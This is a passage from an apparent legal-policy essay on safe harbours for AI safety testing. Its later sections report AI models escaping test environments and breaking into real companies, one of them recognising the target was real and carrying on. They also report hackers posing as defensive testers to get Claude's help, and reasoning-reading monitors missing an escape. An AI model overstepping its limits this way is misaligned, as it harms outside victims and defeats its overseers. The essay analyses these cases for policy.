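Hospitals were reluctant to record mistakes that patients' lawyers might later use against them. Congress therefore allowed them to report errors to specialised bodies called patient safety organizations and made the reports privileged, meaning that courts generally cannot order hospitals to hand them over. The privilege also covers a hospital's internal analysis within its patient safety system. It does not cover medical records, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from that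 system.

The exclusions led to litigation. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who had died after spinal surgery asked for the hospital's incident report. The hospital claimed the privilege because it had created the report in its patient safety system. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required the hospital to record anyway. Two years later, the court softened its position in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*. It held that a hospital could collect such information in the protected system but still had to meet its duties to the state, and that the information needed to meet them was not privileged.

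The Florida Supreme Court took a similar view in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors, and the court ruled that a hospital could not withhold those records by putting them in its patient safety system.

The role of purpose was disputed here too. HHS said in 2016 that material a hospital prepares for some other purpose, such as a state reporting duty, does not qualify for the Act's protection. Some courts then asked whether a hospital had created a document for the sole purpose of reporting to a patient safety organization. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that test in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, because the Act does not require a sole purpose. This is the better reading of the statute, since a hospital that investigates a death usually wants to prevent another one, discipline anyone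 at fault and prepare for a lawsuit.

The Kentucky and Florida courts looked at whether another law already gave someone a claim to the information, which is easier to check than motive. AI law could use the same test. Several states now require large developers to report serious safety incidents, and a developer should not be able to withhold such a report by classifying it as protected research.

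### One chatbot test done three ways

Suppose three teams send ChatGPT the same 1,000 questions about overdoses from invented teenagers and score the answers the same way. OpenAI's staff do it before releasing a new version. A testing company does it under a paid contract with OpenAI. A university lab does it without permission and publishes a paper.

The Common Rule would probably not require ethics review for any of them, because it protects living people and the teenagers are invented. But a legislator looking for a definition of research might well borrow its wording, which universities already know, or use the British categories.

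| | OpenAI's staff | Paid contractor | University lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work systematic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it aim at generalizable knowledge? | Yes, if the team also wants to learn which training methods prevent bad advice | Depends on the contract | Doubtful, if it only measures one version of one chatbot |
| Will the results be public? | Perhaps in part | If OpenAI agrees | Yes |
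| Nearest British category | Audit, if OpenAI has set a maximum failure rate | Audit or service evaluation | Service evaluation |
| Does the tester already have permission? | Yes | Yes | No |

The definition borrowed from medicine could exclude the only team that needs protection, the outside researchers measuring how often one version of ChatGPT fails. That failure rate is valuable to parents, but it is hard to describe as enduring knowledge because it may be out of date within months. OpenAI's experiments with training methods fit the definition better, but OpenAI does not need a safe harbour to study its own models.

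The lab could fix this by rewriting its proposal. Its work would be much easier to call generalizable if it said it was studying whether chatbots drop their safeguards when a user mentions homework, and added two other companies' products. It could still send ChatGPT exactly the same prompts. A good lawyer's wording could therefore help the lab, whereas the Keystone researchers' own wording counted against them, although the wording has little to do with what the testers did in either case.

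A definition of AI safety research should therefore cover tests of a single product, including tests that only measure whether it meets a standard. HackerOne's phrase "testing, evaluation, investigation" already appears to cover such tests, since it does not require the work to produce general knowledge.

Some of the Hastings group's signs would have the opposite implication for AI. In a hospital, outside funding and researchers with no lasting tie to the place are reasons for more scrutiny, because such people may care more about their study than about the patients. In AI testing, the same features suggest that the team does not depend on the developer, which makes its results more credible and is a reason to protect the university lab.

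The medical rules on consent also fit AI testing badly. Patients have the right to refuse to join a study because researchers have power over their bodies and may have reasons to misuse it. OpenAI has more power over the lab than the lab has over OpenAI, and it has a commercial interest in avoiding embarrassing results. If testers needed its consent, a protection meant for vulnerable people would help a large company avoid scrutiny. The people most like patients are those a test could harm, such as customers whose private conversations are exposed by a prompt.

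Kass and colleagues' approach works better here. If the contractor and the lab send the same prompts to the same product and protect the answers equally well, they pose the same risk and should have to take the same precautions. A test that might produce instructions for making a pathogen needs stricter controls, whether a professor or a company's employee runs it. Reviewers could also copy medicine's expedited procedure and let one qualified person approve a low-risk plan, so that a small study does not wait months for a committee.

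Risk alone would not be enough to decide whom the law protects, because a rival could send harmless questions and use the answers to train a competing model. Medicine's experience suggests that the law could distinguish that rival from the lab by looking at what each does with the results. A duty to publish is more useful here than an intention to publish, which proves little about why someone started a project. A court can check whether the tester met the duty, and a rival would have to give away whatever it had learned.

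## How a research exemption could be abused

A duty to publish would discourage a rival that wants to keep what it learns to itself, but people fear other abuses besides copying. Attackers can pose as testers to get a model's help. A company can call the theft of its customers' data "research" to avoid reporting it. There is at least one public case or accusation of each, although no AI safe harbour protected the people involved.

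### Attackers who claim to be testers

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers tried to get into about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

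According to Anthropic's full report, this story gave the hackers enough time to start their campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

A legal safe harbour would not have helped these hackers, because no court would accept stealing data from outsiders as good-faith testing of Claude. A promise to keep researchers' accounts open is riskier, because the hackers could have kept working while Anthropic investigated their claim to be doing research. Such a promise should let a developer suspend an account immediately if the user appears to be attacking an outsider's system, and review the claim afterwards.

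Registration would have made the lie harder to tell, because the hackers would have had to name a firm, and Anthropic could have called it to check. But a government can afford to set up a real firm that would pass this check.

### Competitors who copy a model

Distillation is harder to recognise because each request can be harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

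Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek looked like evaluation. They asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces scores that a company can use in training. An honest lab with several thousand transcripts to score might ask a model to do the same thing.

The case is only indirect evidence that research can be a pretext for copying, because Anthropic did not accuse the companies of posing as outside evaluators. But it said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has strengthened its checks on all three, so honest students and researchers also face stricter checks.

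Outsiders cannot easily judge the accusations. Anthropic relied on IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, most of which the public cannot examine. It also used the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Within a day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to a lack of evidence and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

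Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The Chinese government responded in September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory. Its commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

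Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A safe harbour therefore needs to exclude using answers from someone else's model to build a competing product, as HackerOne's text does, without excluding distillation itself. Such use is difficult to prove because the training happens on the rival's computers. A US court can order a company to hand over its training records, but would have much more trouble enforcing that order in China.

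### Companies that relabel a breach as research

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found login keys in the code, and used them to download the names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's data security after a similar breach in 2014, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified in that investigation.

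Sullivan and some of his staff tracked down the hackers. Uber paid them $100,000, supposedly as a bug bounty, in return for deleting the data and signing a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research into vulnerabilities. The agreement did not mention that they had downloaded data. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. The breach stayed hidden for more than a year, until a new chief executive found out, dismissed Sullivan and disclosed it.

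In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, which means knowingly concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. One of the hackers had already pleaded guilty to violating the CFAA.

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. Writing for a federal appeals court, Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*. Under the CFAA, a person needs permission at the moment of access, and the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". In its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case, though his petition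 concerned only the obstruction charge.

McKeown also considered what would happen if companies could grant or withdraw permission retroactively. Hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to excuse them. A company could also withdraw permission from an honest researcher, making work a crime even though it was lawful when it was done.

Under this reasoning, if a developer changes its policy halfway through an AI lab's study, the change can end the lab's permission but should not make its earlier prompts unauthorised. The court left open whether a bug bounty can authorise access in advance, so a researcher who needs to get past a real barrier should ask for explicit permission first. The same rule is harsh for someone who gets past that barrier by mistake and reports it the same day. The company can promise not to sue them, but it cannot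 authorise their access retroactively.

If a tester extracted thousands of customers' conversations, an AI developer could be tempted to conceal the breach by paying the tester a bug bounty, as Uber did with hackers in 2016. To prevent this, a safe harbour should protect the tester without changing what the developer must tell regulators or customers. Any bounty agreement should also state accurately what data the tester took.

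### Judging research by its design

Uber's agreement was false, so a court easily rejected it. It is harder to judge a project that includes real research but may exist mainly for another reason. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between countries, had to judge such a project in 2014, in Australia's case against Japan over whaling in the Antarctic.

The international whaling treaty lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", even though countries have agreed to stop commercial whaling. Each government issues its own permits and decides how many whales they cover, according to EPThinkTank (2014), a blog by the European Parliament's researchers. Japan permitted a programme called JARPA II to kill about 850 minke whales a year, and smaller numbers of fin and humpback whales, and it sold the meat.

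In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice focused on the words "for purposes of" and asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not define scientific research. The headnote calls the court's test an objective standard. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by Lancaster University (2014), the answer could not "depend simply on that state's perception".

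The judges looked at things they could check, including whether Japan needed to kill the whales, how it had decided how many to kill, how many it actually killed and what it had published. They found no evidence that Japan had seriously studied non-lethal methods when it set the sample sizes. In some years its ships killed far fewer whales than planned, yet Japan still said it could get useful results, which suggested that the target was too high. The programme had produced only two peer-reviewed papers since 2005.

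The court accepted that JARPA II, Japan's whaling programme, broadly involved scientific research but held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of research. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* says the court found that Japan had killed more whales than was reasonable. The judges did not have to determine Japanese officials' private motives. Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme, provided that the sales were not the reason it killed so many whales.

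This is a good way to treat a tester who hopes for a bounty or a promotion, since that benefit is harmless if the project would have looked much the same without it. But a test based on stated aims gives people a reason to choose aims that will pass it. Japan started a redesigned whaling programme the next year, with new aims and a target of 333 minke whales.

### Four questions about an AI test

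A court could examine an AI project in the same way. Suppose a lab wants to know how often ChatGPT gives overdose advice to teenagers, and OpenAI accuses it of collecting training data.

The court could start by checking whether the team's prompts fit any plan it wrote before the work began. A study of overdose advice needs questions from invented teenagers, but it doesn't need ten thousand programming problems with worked solutions. Red-teamers often can't know in advance what will get past a safeguard, so dated notes made during the work should count too.

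The team should also be able to explain its sample size. If ChatGPT gives bad advice in about 4% of conversations, the team needs about 1,500 conversations to measure that rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. If it collected 150,000, it would have to explain why it needed the other 148,500. It might have a good reason, such as a plan to compare a hundred kinds of user.

The data a team keeps reveals less about its purpose, because a rival and an honest lab would want the same transcripts. The court should ask whether anyone used the transcripts for training, and whether the team deleted private data it did not need.

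Finally, it matters whether the team told anyone what it found. A prompt report to OpenAI and a published paper would support its account, while two years of silence would be hard to explain. A paper that several journals rejected should still count, because it shows that the team tried to share its findings.

### What each filter stops and whom it catches

A safe harbour can also include conditions that exclude likely abusers from the start. All of them exclude some honest people too.

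| Filter | Abuse it stops | Honest researcher it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Research must be the sole purpose | A rival that tests for flaws and collects training data at the same time | An artist who tests an image generator and may also sue its developer |
| Research must be the primary purpose | A project that uses a little research as cover | A start-up whose tests mainly improve its own safety product |
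| Ban on extortion and resale | Hackers who demand money to keep quiet, and brokers who sell flaws | A consultant who warns paying clients first |
| Query limits | Copying in bulk | A lab that measures rare failures |
| Logs | A story about research that someone invents after getting caught | A journalist whose notes could identify a source |
| Registration | Banned users who return under new names | A hobbyist without an institution, or an employee who fears retaliation |
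| Loss of protection after harm | Careless testing | A careful tester who triggers a fault nobody could have foreseen |

The ban on extortion and resale best balances preventing abuse with protecting honest research. It would have excluded Uber's hackers, and honest researchers can usually comply without changing their work. It should define extortion as threatening to withhold or release the details of a flaw unless somebody pays, so that a researcher can still ask what a bounty pays before sending in a report.

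"Solely" is too strict for someone like Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, because his research also served his interest in protecting artists' work. "Primarily" would probably protect him, but a rival could spend most of its prompts on a genuine safety study and use the rest to collect training data. The court's approach to whaling deals with this better, because a judge can ask whether the study needed those extra prompts.

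Per-account query limits could work badly as a defence against distillation. Anthropic reported sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. If four researchers divided 4,000 questions equally among their own accounts, each would send 1,000, so a limit would stop them before it stopped the average fraudulent account.

A limit on each project would be harder to evade, because Anthropic can link accounts through payment methods and timing. But it could still block good research. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, a lab needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. That is about twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A sensible limit would let researchers exceed it if they explained why they needed to.

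Other signs of distillation also appear in evaluations. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts concentrated on a narrow ability, and a well-run evaluation can look just like that. The subject of the prompts is a better clue, because answers about overdoses from a chatbot that often refuses to discuss them are not much use to a company that wants a better programming model.

Logs take little effort to keep and help honest researchers prove what they did. A dishonest tester could edit their logs, but the developer can compare them with its own record of the prompts. A journalist could show the sensitive parts of their logs to a judge without giving them to the developer.

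If testers register with the developer, it learns which accounts are theirs and could make its chatbot more careful when they use it. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable showed that a developer can change a model's behaviour without telling the user. A university or public body could instead hold the testers' names and reveal them only if there was evidence of serious abuse, making it harder for the developer to treat testers differently.

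A rule that removes protection after any harm is easy to apply but unfair to careful testers. A better standard would be whether the tester took reasonable precautions, much like the Justice Department's standard of whether the work was designed to avoid harm. Mistakes also add up when a safe harbour uses several filters. If six filters each independently excluded 5% of honest researchers, about a quarter of them would fail at least one.

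### An invented example of screening

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a developer for protected access, and 100 of them are malicious. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real proportion. The developer's screening rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones.

The screen stops 90 of the 100 malicious applicants and lets in the other 10. It also refuses 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Although the screen is right nine times out of ten for both groups, 11 of every 12 people it refuses are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

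Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the access allows. The developer loses 11 honest researchers for every malicious applicant it stops, so the harm prevented must outweigh the value of the 11 researchers' work. Help with making a pathogen could easily lead to that much harm, but permission to ask an ordinary chatbot about overdoses does not, because a malicious applicant can already ask as a paying customer.

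An appeal would give many of the wrongly refused honest researchers access. Suppose everyone who was refused applies again to a second reviewer who is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's. This reviewer admits 891 of the 990 honest applicants but also 9 of the 90 malicious ones, which raises the number of malicious people with access from 10 to 19. In practice the mistakes would not be independent. If the first reviewer refused a hobbyist for not belonging to a university, the second would probably do the same.

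With later review, all 10,000 applicants could start work immediately. No honest researcher would be shut out at the beginning, but all 100 malicious applicants would have a chance to do harm. If the developer detected 60 of them and could identify half of those, only 30 would face a lawsuit or prosecution. If it detected 90 but could still identify only half, 45 would.

Both steps can fail in practice. The hackers who breached Uber first signed their agreements under pseudonyms, and Uber had to investigate further to learn their real names. The public might never have heard about the breach if the company had kept the same chief executive. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, but identifying someone doesn't help much if they live where US courts can't reach them.

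A developer could also register applicants without vetting them. If registration let it identify 90% of detected abusers instead of half, 54 of the 60 would face consequences instead of 30, and the developer would not have refused any honest applicant. Some people, including some malicious ones, would still stay away because they did not want to give their names. The developer would still need to screen people who want help with pathogens.

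### Whether downloadable models make abuse irrelevant

Anyone can download the weights of a capable model and remove its safeguards, so an attacker has little reason to join a safe harbour that requires a name and a research plan. The extra risk from a safe harbour therefore depends on what it offers that an attacker can't get elsewhere.

Protection from a contract claim is of very little use to a serious criminal. A protected account with the normal safeguards isn't much more useful, because it has the same abilities as an ordinary one, though it might stay open longer after suspicious requests. But an account without safeguards is useful if the developer's model is much better than any downloadable one. Even a six-month lead could matter if the newer model can do a dangerous task that the downloadable ones can't.

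The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, but they still used Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would catch them. That suggests Claude was better for their purpose, or at least more convenient, than the models they could download at the time. This is only one case, and the gap may change with each new release.

Downloadable models don't solve the other two problems. A company that wants to copy the best model still needs that model's answers, and a company that wants to hide a breach isn't looking for a model. To measure how much more an attacker could do with its model than with a downloadable one, the developer could give the same dangerous task to its own model, with its safeguards removed, and to the best downloadable model. If they did equally well, refusing honest researchers access to that ability would protect very few people.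 If only the developer's model succeeded, strict screening would be much easier to justify.

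## Harm and crimes that a developer cannot excuse

A researcher who passes the strictest screening and has the developer's written permission may still face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. The developer can give up its own claims, but not those of an outsider whose server crashes during the test. It also cannot permit a tester to make something the state has banned. These limits matter most for tests of AI agents that can reach other people's computers, and for tests of whether a model will produce illegal material.

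### Security tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The search found three break-ins, which Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed.

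All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these exercises to learn how well a model can hack before releasing it, so it had left off the safeguards that normally block hacking. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They also told each model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

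| Model | What it did | Harm to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour |
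| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It gained access to the company's systems | It stopped after recognising that the target was real |

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely but does not consider it more severe than the others.

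Anthropic identified the first three cases on 24 July and began telling the victims on 27 July. The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest break-ins dated from April.

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty set-up, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It then reran parts of the tests with altered evidence, and by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. METR is now investigating all four cases, under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

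Other developers had similar accidents. According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), Meta disclosed one, and the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a security test in May.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

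The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sees all this as an old problem with known remedies. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, November 2026) argues that the companies failed to take basic precautions when they tested models on internet-connected systems, and that poor monitoring kept developers from detecting most of the break-ins until long afterwards. It lists the Australian healthcare system's website among the victims.

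Anthropic's account largely supports them. According to the company, the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. The OpenAI case is harder, because checking for open connections would not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about. But live monitoring might still have caught the models after they got out.

### Why hacking law fits these cases badly

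If a person had done what these models did, the case would be fairly simple. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that anyone who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would violate the CFAA. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company is liable when an autonomous agent does the same.

The Act is hard to apply here because it punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Anthropic's staff intended a model to attack a practice machine, but they did not intend it to attack a real company and didn't know that it had.

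A prosecutor would have difficulty attributing the model's intent to the company. A company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and AI does not have intent in the conventional legal sense. A prosecutor could instead treat the model like a dog whose owner orders it to bite someone, where liability depends on what the owner intended. As the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out, this doesn't help against OpenAI, which did not know what its models were going to do.

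Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but prosecutors may not be able to prove it here either. The legal news site Above the Law compares OpenAI's experiment to a crash test and doubts that it was criminally reckless, since the company tried to contain its models and never told them to attack Hugging Face. The site also notes that in June the White House ordered the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". The order can change which cases prosecutors bring first, but they must still prove everything the Act requires.

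Requiring intent also creates a bad incentive. If a tester watching the logs sees an agent enter a real company's network and lets it continue, it is much easier to argue that the access is intentional, because the tester knows about it. A tester who never looks at the logs has a better defence to a criminal charge, despite being more careless.

A victim who sues under the CFAA must also prove intentional access, and the Act bars claims over the negligent design of software. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online, a question that the drafters of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 did not contemplate.

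### What a negligence claim would ask

Negligence law suits these accidents better because it does not require intent. A victim would have to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable tester would have, and so caused a loss that the law allows them to recover.

Anthropic has described much of what reasonable care would involve. In its July post, the company said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also said that the models would probably not have gone online if their instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. These precautions cost little compared with a break-in. American judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm. If a hypothetical $5,000 network check would remove a 1% chance of $2 million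 in damage, skipping it would be careless because the expected harm is $20,000.

A court would also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A victim's lawyer would cite Anthropic's statement that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview searched for user credentials. Since July, testers have also had public warning that a capable agent given a hacking exercise might attack the wrong target.

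Winning compensation may be harder than proving carelessness. Many US courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company that spent a month investigating a break-in might recover less than one whose equipment the intruder had damaged. Responsibility can also be hard to divide. Anthropic wrote the instructions, Irregular built the environment, and each had a chance to notice the open connection. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the parties who hold the evidence may have different interests in how others interpret it.

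Candour carries some legal risk for a developer. US evidence rules generally stop a victim from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but it is less clear that they protect the investigation that led to those improvements. Anthropic published detailed criticism of its own models and one full transcript, though a cautious lawyer might have advised it to publish much less.

### Relief for victims and liability for developers

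On 13 November, the Trump administration's AI task force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. The task force feared that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on voluntary reports, according to *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026).

This relief is for organisations that are attacked. Hugging Face might benefit if a regulator asked about its security, but OpenAI would not, because its models did the hacking. The statement offers no relief to an independent lab whose agent breaks into a clinic. Leniency from regulators also does not prevent lawsuits.

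The draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, according to Hashim and colleagues. Victims would no longer need to prove that anyone meant to attack them. But the rule could harm independent research if it made no allowance for who ran the test. If a university lab ran a developer's model on a poorly isolated network, the developer could have to pay for the lab's mistake, which would give it good reason to refuse such labs access.

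Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes liability exemptions for AI developers. He told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make companies liable for what they build. Uren uses the hearing to argue for ordinary lawsuits, and describes the break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures than to AI magic.

In a lawsuit, a court can examine the precautions taken in a particular test without waiting for Congress to define good practice, and any damages go to the victim. But victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July learned of their break-ins only because the company had searched for them. If liability were the only rule, a developer would have a financial reason not to search 141,006 old test runs for evidence against itself. A duty to report would make lawsuits work better because victims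 would learn of the break-ins.

### Whether independent testers should get the same relief

The break-ins described above all happened in tests run by developers, their contractors or a government institute. Independent testers may be no safer, because they have less money to build secure environments. But most of them use public products with the normal safeguards on, and Anthropic found that the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The greater danger comes from labs that have special access without safeguards or run downloadable models.

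The law could reasonably protect a careful tester, inside or outside a company, from prosecution and regulatory fines after an accident. The victim, such as a clinic, should still be able to claim compensation, because it never agreed to take part in the experiment and should not have to pay alone for damage caused by research that benefits everyone.

Suppose a university lab wants to test whether an AI agent that books medical appointments will misuse patients' records. The table shows how the lab could avoid the main mistakes of 2026.

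| Condition | What went wrong in Anthropic's tests | What the lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Nobody had properly checked that the machines were offline | Build a copy of a clinic's website, then try to reach the internet from the test machine before starting |
| Clear limits | The instructions named no systems as out of bounds | List the permitted systems in the instructions and block all others |
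| Supervision | Runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time | Run the agent only when someone can watch and stop it |

A good instruction is not enough to contain a model, because the model may ignore it. Automatic monitoring can fail too. In a test, Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks where network traffic goes would not depend on the model's explanation.

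Insurance matters more for a small lab than for a developer, because a victim can collect little from a few academics. It would be difficult to price, however. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to tests with a different design. A general insurance requirement would also exclude most hobbyists, so it should apply only if an agent can act on the live internet or lacks its normal safeguards. Somebody who types questions into a chatbot is very unlikely to damage an outsider's computer.

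Testers should have to report a break-in to the victim as well as to a regulator. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery can still allow a long delay. Anthropic roughly met that deadline in July, months after the first of those break-ins. Such a deadline also rewards testers who avoid looking for break-ins, so to get relief, a tester should have to review the network logs within a few days of each test.

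### Why testing an image generator can be a crime

Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material requires asking it to. If the safeguards fail, the test creates an illegal image.

In Britain it is a crime to create, possess or distribute this material, and the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes images made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, explained that testers could commit an offence even if they created an image by accident (IWF (2025)). The developer's consent makes no difference, and its own staff face the same legal risk. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another peer, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the bill, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tried to test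 for it.

It can be a crime to keep an abuse image as evidence, even for an hour. Almost no other risk restricts testers in this way. If a lab gets overdose advice from ChatGPT, for example, it can lawfully save the answer, show it to colleagues and count how often it occurs.

Indirect tests exist, but they have limits. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model that can produce images of both children and nude adults can combine the two. A developer could test for each ability separately, or remove one type of image from the training data. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports early results that cast doubt on the second method. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and colleagues filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as "child", but the model could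 still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses.

### Britain's plan for authorised testers

The government proposed a solution in November 2025. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The testers must be investigating whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has made or adapted it for that purpose.

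The defence can cover more than images of children. The listed offences also include possessing extreme pornography, creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and possessing written advice on how to abuse children. So a tester could check a chatbot as well as an image generator.

The Act doesn't limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and child-protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds government staff. A university could qualify under the Act's wording, but none of these documents commits ministers to accepting one.

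Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover their costs and create fines for breaches. The government said a group of experts would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after researchers' wellbeing. The minister promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Parliament must approve the regulations, but it will not vote on who gets authorisation.

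The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations under it, and they do not appear to have done so yet. A British tester who produces an illegal image today therefore has no more protection than before the Act. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not come into force by August. If it takes effect before the testing regulations do, investigating such a tool could become riskier for outsiders, although police, intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have their own defences.

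Even when it works, the scheme will only permit testing, not require any developer to do it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

Strict advance approval is easier to defend here than for any other kind of AI testing. An impostor in this scheme would get legal cover for the material itself, whereas one who gets into a bias study gains very little. The group that needs access is also small, and a few well-equipped teams could test many models. But ministers should also authorise testers other than developers and their chosen partners. At least some testers should be free to choose which models they examine and to publish failure rates without the developer's consent.

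Less drastic rules can work for intimate images of adults. Creating such an image is a crime when the person shown has not consented, so researchers can avoid the crime by recruiting adults who agree to let them use their photographs. Children cannot give that consent, so tests for child abuse material need a legal defence.

### American law and the missing safe harbour

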